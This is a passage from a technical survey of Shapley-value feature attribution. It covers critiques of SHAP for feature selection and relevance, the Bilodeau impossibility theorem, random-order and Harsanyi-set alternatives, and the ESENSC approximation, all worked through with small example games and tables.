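With a suitable reference case, the formula gives Lipton's answer. If the reference is a beetle that has both mutations but grew up at another temperature, the mutations score 0 because both beetles have them, and the temperature gets all the credit. Someone who asks why this beetle differs from one without mutations needs a different reference. So the formula can answer a contrastive question only if the person applying it knows the contrast, which the axioms can't supply.

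Separately, the evidence on whether the scores help people is mixed. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Kaur and others, in which many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP showed and trusted it too much. A 2019 study by Weerts and others found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether predictions were correct. In the 2013 experiment with IME, however, explanations seemed to improve students' understanding of a model.

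### Choosing features

Many people select features by scoring them all with Shapley values and keeping the highest few. *Shapley values for feature selection* (Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen, 2021) uses small games to show that the axioms can be counterproductive for this purpose.

In their taxicab game, three people live along the same road. The fare is 3 to the first person's home, 7 to the second's and 10 to the third's, and a coalition is worth the fare to its furthest member's home. All three travel the first stretch, so by symmetry each gets a third of its fare of 3. The second and third split the next 4, and the third gets the last 3. By additivity, each person's score is the sum of their shares, which gives 1, 3 and 6. But if the players are features and the goal is the best small model, the third feature alone is worth 10, so the other two add nothing. They get positive scores because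 they would be useful if the third were missing.

In another game, the ranking itself is misleading. Player 1 is worth nothing alone but raises any other coalition to the maximum:

| Coalition | {1} | {2} | {3} | {1,2} | {1,3} | {2,3} | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Value** | 0 | 7 | 7 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 10 |

Player 1 adds 0 when it joins first and 3 otherwise, so its score is 2. The other two players score 4 each. Keeping the two highest scorers gives {2,3}, the only pair worth less than 10.

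Symmetry is a problem when two features are identical, because it gives both the same score although one is redundant. Efficiency is a poor fit for measures that penalise extra features, such as the Akaike information criterion. Under such a measure, a subset can be worth more than the full set, and the scores, which add up to the value of the full set, then total less than the value of the best subset.

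Fryer and colleagues then simulated data where the right choice of features was known. The target was the sum of three independent features, X1 to X3, plus some noise. A fourth feature, Z, was the same sum with different noise, so it added nothing once the other three were known. Dividing R² among the features gave Z the highest score, 0.26 compared with 0.16 for each of the others. Average absolute SHAP values for a model trained on a million cases also put Z first, with 1.4 compared with 1.1 for the others. A user who kept the top three features would therefore drop one that the best model needs. SAGE correctly ranked Z last, with a score of 1 compared with 4 for each of the others.

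SAGE seems to have succeeded here because it used marginal removal. For the best predictor, X1 + X2 + X3, marginal removal gives 4 to each of these features and 0 to Z, close to the published scores. SAGE's official definition uses conditional removal, which would give Z about 4.1 and the others 2.6 each. SAGE also did well in a second simulation. In a third, based on the game in the table, both SAGE and SHAP gave the lowest score to the feature that belonged to both of the best pairs.

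The reply is that Shapley's axioms describe a way to divide credit, and choosing a subset of features is a different problem. Fryer and colleagues note that an exact calculation evaluates every subset anyway, so one can pick the best directly from the results. When that takes too much computation, Shapley scores may still be a useful shortcut, as they were for choosing pixels in the SAGE experiments. But their usefulness has to be tested, since the axioms don't guarantee it.

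### Features that are irrelevant to the decision

In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Joao Marques-Silva and Xuanxiang Huang (2023) evaluate Shapley scores against a logic-based definition of feature relevance. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their actual values keeps the output the same, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature would make it insufficient. A feature is relevant to the decision if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

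Irrelevance in this sense is weaker than being a null player. Suppose a classifier returns 1 if x1 = 1 or x2 = 0, and the input being explained is (1, 1). Because x1 = 1 guarantees the output and x2 = 1 does not, {x1} is the only minimal sufficient set and x2 is irrelevant. If all four inputs are equally likely, the average output is 0.75. It rises to 1 if only x1 is known and falls to 0.5 if only x2 is known. The Shapley values are therefore 0.375 for x1 and −0.125 for x2. This violates no axiom, because x2 changes the output when x1 is 0 and so is not a null player.

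*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) reports that an irrelevant feature can outscore a relevant one, and that a relevant feature can score exactly zero. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outscore relevant ones in yes-or-no classifiers with any number of features. These results concern exact scores, so better sampling would not change them.

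Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores*, a paper for the AAAI conference, give an example with two features. The model returns 1 whenever x1 = 1. If x1 = 0, it returns −0.5 when x2 = 0 and 1.5 when x2 = 1. The case is again (1, 1), and all inputs are equally likely:

| Coalition | None | x1 | x2 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Average output** | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 | 1 |
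| **Is the output guaranteed?** | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Feature x1 adds 0.25 if it joins first and subtracts 0.25 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 0. Feature x2 adds 0.50 if it joins first and nothing if it joins second, so it scores 0.25. Yet x1 settles the output by itself, and x2 is irrelevant. (The paper treats outputs within 0.5 of each other as the same. With that tolerance 1.5 would count as 1 and x2 would be relevant too, so the example needs a smaller one.)

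Baseline removal has the same problem. In another of their examples, the model returns 1 if x1 = 1 and twice x2 otherwise. For the input (1, 1) and a baseline of (0, 0), x1 scores 0 and x2 scores 1, although x1 = 1 alone again guarantees the output.

### The game proposed at AAAI 2025

Létoffé and colleagues keep the Shapley formula but apply it to a different game. In their main proposal, a coalition has value 1 if it is sufficient for the output and 0 if it isn't. In the table above, the values become 0, 1, 0 and 1, so x1 scores 1 and x2 scores 0.

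They prove that a feature scores zero in this game exactly when it is irrelevant, meaning that it belongs to no minimal sufficient set. Adding features to a sufficient set leaves it sufficient, so a marginal contribution is always 0 or 1. It is 1 when feature i turns an insufficient set S into a sufficient one. S ∪ {i} then contains a minimal sufficient set, which must include i because no subset of S is sufficient. Conversely, if i belongs to a minimal sufficient set, it contributes 1 when added to the rest of that set. The Shapley formula gives every coalition a positive weight, so one such contribution makes the score positive.

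The new game also has drawbacks. Its scores are never negative and always add up to 1, so they show neither the direction nor the size of a feature's effect. A single input can make a set of features insufficient, even if that input could never occur in practice. For some classifiers represented as logical circuits, ordinary Shapley values can be computed efficiently, but Létoffé and colleagues prove that computing the new scores is NP-hard, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist.

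They therefore also propose a game that takes less computation, in which a coalition's value is the share of inputs that give the same output as the case. Users can compute its scores with standard SHAP software by replacing the model with a function that returns 1 when the output is the same and 0 otherwise. Across six small decision trees with 112 cases in total, the software ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one in 43 cases with the original model and in none with the replacement function. But when a yes-or-no classifier outputs 1 for the case, the replacement function is identical to the classifier, so the scores don't change. In the "x1 = 1 or x2 = 0" example, x2 would still score −0.125.

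Létoffé and colleagues conclude that the problem comes from the game rather than the formula. This is right for models with numerical outputs. An average output of 1 could mean that the output is always 1, or that it is 0 half the time and 2 the other half, so no formula could recover relevance from the averages alone. Their conclusion is less clearly right for yes-or-no classifiers, where an average of 1 does mean that the output is always 1. A different formula could use that information, but it would have to give up additivity.

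Whether there was a fault is also debatable. The original game measures how the average output changes as features become known. In the example with scores of 0 and 0.25, learning x1 raises the average in one order and lowers it by the same amount in the other, so x1 correctly receives an attribution of zero. It is a mistake to conclude from this that x1 had no influence on the decision.

### The impossibility theorem

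Other users read the scores as a guide to what would happen if a feature changed. Kumar and colleagues give a simple case where this fails. A model with one feature, x, returns 2 − (x − 1)², and x is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. At x = 1 the output is 2 and the average output is 0, so the feature scores 2. The output is already at its maximum there, so raising x would lower it, but a person might conclude from the high positive score that raising x would help.

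*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general result about such inferences for any method that is complete and linear. Completeness, which is the same as efficiency, means that the scores add up to the difference between the output and the average output over some reference distribution. Linearity means that, whenever the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

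Now fix a case, a feature and a small range around the feature's value. Choose any two ways in which the output might behave as the feature moves through that range, such as rising and falling. A test looks only at the scores and guesses which behaviour the model has. Its specificity is the lowest probability, over all models with the first behaviour, that it guesses the first. Its sensitivity is the lowest probability, over all models with the second behaviour, that it guesses the second. The theorem states that

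$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1.$$

A coin toss achieves 1, so no test based on the scores has a better guarantee than random guessing.

The theorem applies when the reference distribution gives some weight to values of the feature just outside the range, and the class of possible models is rich enough to combine either behaviour inside the range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second condition.

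The proof builds a model with any chosen behaviour inside the range and any chosen score. For example, let a feature be spread evenly between −1 and 1, with a value of 0 in the case to explain, and let the range run from −0.2 to 0.2. Consider these two models:

$$f(z) = z - 3.125\max(|z|-0.2,\,0), \qquad g(z) = -z - 3.125\max(|z|-0.2,\,0).$$

Inside the range, f rises and g falls. Both return 0 at z = 0 and have an average output of −1, so the feature scores 1 in both. Replacing 3.125 with a different number can produce any other score without changing either model inside the range. The score depends on the average output over all values of the feature, so outputs far from z = 0 can affect it more than outputs nearby.

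The theorem covers Integrated Gradients and SHAP with marginal or baseline removal. Conditional removal is not linear in this sense when features are correlated. In model B, it gives x2 a score of 0.10, although the part of the model that depends on x2 is zero. When the features are independent, however, conditional and marginal removal agree, and the two models above are counterexamples to both. Methods that use only the model's behavior near the input, such as taking its gradient, fall outside the theorem. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient gives the right answer for small enough changes to the input.

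Bilodeau's theorem is about what users can infer from the scores. SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy both of its requirements, so Sarpong and Commey are inaccurate when they describe it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) objects that it is unsurprising for a linear summary to fail on highly complex models, and offers its own impossibility result for very simple functions. It proposes scoring groups of features instead of single ones. However, the models in Bilodeau's proof are themselves simple, although the range of models that the user can't rule out must be rich.

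The best reply to the theorem is that it concerns the worst case, and a user who knows more about the model may do better. If the model is linear, for instance, dividing a feature's score by the difference between the feature's value and its average gives the coefficient. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also looked at typical cases. For a family of one-feature models with a random coefficient, they proved that the sign of the score differs from the sign of the model's slope between 25% and 50% of the time.

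They then trained ten neural networks on each of several data sets and moved each feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing, both at predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output and at detecting whether the output was sensitive to it. Gradients and LIME sometimes did better on simple tabular data, but no method did well on images. The first test used a naive reading of the scores, in which a higher score means that raising the feature will raise the output. This reading fails even for a linear model, where a feature with a negative coefficient and a below-average value gets a positive score, although raising it lowers the output. The experiment is still relevant because published work has read scores this way.

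Bilodeau and colleagues also cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem shows that this conclusion doesn't follow from the values. They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on inputs suited to that question. In their experiments, 20 runs with different values of one feature were enough to establish the correct answers. Most Shapley estimates need far more runs.

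### The Weber and Harsanyi sets

If the four axioms don't settle what a good explanation is, one response is to give up some of them. Il Idrissi and colleagues describe two large families of rules that contain the Shapley value. The Weber set consists of the random-order values, which can weight the joining orders unequally. The Harsanyi set consists of rules that split each coalition's dividend among its members in any fixed, nonnegative proportions. The Shapley value is the rule in the Weber set that weights all orders equally, and the rule in the Harsanyi set that splits each dividend equally.

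Every rule in the Weber set is also in the Harsanyi set. In a given order, a coalition's dividend goes to the member who joins last, so a random order gives each member a share equal to its chance of being last. But the Harsanyi set also contains rules outside the Weber set, such as one that gives the whole dividend of {1,2} to player 1, that of {2,3} to player 2, and that of {1,3} to player 3. Player 1 would have to join after 2, 2 after 3, and 3 after 1, which no order allows. By Weber's results, such a rule must give some player a negative score in a game where adding a player never lowers a coalition's value.

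Il Idrissi and colleagues argue that efficiency is the only axiom that matters for explanation, because it ties the scores to the quantity the user asked about. This claim is too strong, because efficiency alone would allow a rule to give all the credit to a feature that does nothing. Both of their families of rules exclude this because they also satisfy the null player axiom.

They also describe proportional marginal effects, a method that divides the variance of a model's output without using these fixed proportions. In their example, the model adds x1 and x2 and ignores x3, which is correlated with x1. With a correlation of 0.9, the Shapley shares of the variance are about 0.30, 0.50 and 0.20. Proportional marginal effects gives 0.50, 0.50 and 0 at any correlation. As with PMVD for linear regression, its proportions depend on the game, so it does not satisfy additivity.

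### Rules that drop symmetry

Asymmetric Shapley values, which make causes join before their effects, belong to the Weber set. They can also stop copies of x1 from lowering its conditional score in model B. If the copies are effects of x1, they join later and score zero, so x1's score stays at 0.40. The user doesn't need a full causal diagram, since partial knowledge of which features come first can rule out some orders. Kumar and colleagues consider this flexibility a drawback, because the scores then depend on how much the user knows.

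*Priority-Aware Shapley Value* combines such rules about order with a weight λ for each player. It builds an order from the end. Among the first t players in the order, only those that no other player among them has to follow could have joined last. Write $M_t$ for this set and $\pi_t$ for the player who does join at position t. The probability of a permitted order is then proportional to

$$\prod_{t=1}^{n} \frac{\lambda_{\pi_t}\,|M_t|}{\sum_{k \in M_t}\lambda_k}.$$

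With equal weights every factor is 1, so all the permitted orders are equally likely. A larger weight makes a player more likely to join late. The dragon game shows the effect of both ingredients:

| Rule | Fighter | Wizard | Bard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 350 | 450 | 200 |
| Wizard must join before fighter | 566.7 | 200 | 233.3 |
| No fixed order, fighter has double weight | 416.7 | 375 | 208.3 |

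The fighter gains in both cases because more partners are already there when it joins later. When features duplicate each other, joining later reduces a feature's credit instead. An analyst who places causes before their effects therefore gives the causes more credit for information they share with those effects, but less credit for outcomes that need both.

The method has its own uniqueness theorem, which starts from Weber's axioms for random-order values and adds one that excludes the forbidden orders. The remaining axioms require choices in proportion to the weights, and equal probabilities when the weights are equal. But the axioms determine the formula uniquely only if the probability of an order has a particular product form, which the paper assumes partly because it makes sampling efficient. This assumption is harder to defend as a principle of fairness than symmetry is.

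The paper tests the rule on a neural network that predicts income from 12 census features. One set of order restrictions put four demographic features before the rest. A second, more detailed set included relations suggested by an AI system, such as education before occupation. The scores changed noticeably between the two sets. Adding or deleting one restriction in the second set usually changed the scores by less than 5% overall, although a few restrictions had larger effects. Varying each feature's weight from 1/256 to 256 hardly changed the score for marital status, while the scores for native country and relationship were the most unstable. These checks can help a user find the assumptions that need the most care, but they don't test whether those assumptions are true.

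The impossibility theorem applies to all of these rules. With marginal removal, every random-order value is complete and linear in Bilodeau and colleagues' sense, because neither property involves symmetry.

### ESENSC, a cheaper rule with its own theorem

Hiraki, Kongo and colleagues (2026), in *ESENSC*, replace the Shapley formula to save computation. Their rule uses only the smallest and largest coalitions, and works as follows:

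1. For each feature, take what it adds alone, v(i) − v(∅), and what it adds when it joins last, v(N) − v(N without i).
2. Average the two.
3. Add up the averages. If they don't match the total to be divided, share the difference equally among the features for which at least one of the two amounts is not zero.

In the dragon game, the averages equal the midpoints in KernelSHAP's regression (200, 300 and 50), and adding 150 to each gives the Shapley values again.

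ESENSC and the Shapley formula always give the same values when the game has no interactions among more than two features, but they can differ otherwise. Suppose that in a game with four features, the full set and {2,3,4} are worth 1, every other coalition that contains feature 1 is worth 0.1, and the rest are worth 0. Feature 1 never lowers the value of a coalition, and its Shapley value is 0.075. But the averages in step 2 are 0.05 for feature 1 and 0.45 for each of the others. They add up to 0.4 too much, so ESENSC subtracts 0.1 from each, which leaves feature 1 with −0.05. ESENSC also gives zero to any feature that adds nothing when it joins first or last, even if it changes the value when it joins in between.

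Hiraki and colleagues prove that ESENSC is the only rule that satisfies five axioms, except when there are three features. The first two axioms are efficiency and null player. The third requires each pair's dividend to be split equally in games without larger interactions. The fourth keeps the difference between two features' scores fixed when their relative contributions stay the same and the same features share the remainder. The Shapley value also satisfies these four. The fifth allows the scores to depend on at most 2n + 2 coalition values, where n is the number of features, which excludes the Shapley value when there are four or more features. With three features, the limit is no restriction because there are only eight coalitions, and with one or two, ESENSC and the Shapley value are identical.

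This last axiom is a limit on computation, and Hiraki and colleagues present it as one. ESENSC keeps symmetry but gives up additivity, because the group of features that share the remainder can change when two games are added. Theorems of this kind show that uniqueness alone is weak support for a rule, since a different list of axioms makes a different rule unique.

With 16 features, ESENSC needs 34 coalition values, while the exact Shapley formula needs 65,536. With 512 features, ESENSC needs 1,026, about a tenth of the 10,250 model evaluations that Hiraki and colleagues allowed for a method that samples joining orders. Running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of features.

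They measured accuracy as agreement with exact Shapley values under marginal removal, using neural networks and boosted trees trained on California house prices and on credit data. ESENSC's scores were consistently close to the exact values, and on the credit data, which had between 6 and 16 features, the rank correlation stayed close to 1. ESENSC was generally more accurate than KernelSHAP and the other approximations they tried. The comparison with TreeSHAP is less informative, because its path-dependent version uses a different game and its interventional version is exact for its background rows.

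The evidence covers only small problems because computing exact scores is infeasible for larger ones. In the housing data, every feature beyond the original eight was random noise, which a good model should mostly ignore. Hiraki and colleagues acknowledge that ESENSC may miss interactions that appear only in medium-sized coalitions. Sampling methods can reduce their error by evaluating more coalitions, but more computation won't bring ESENSC closer to the Shapley value.
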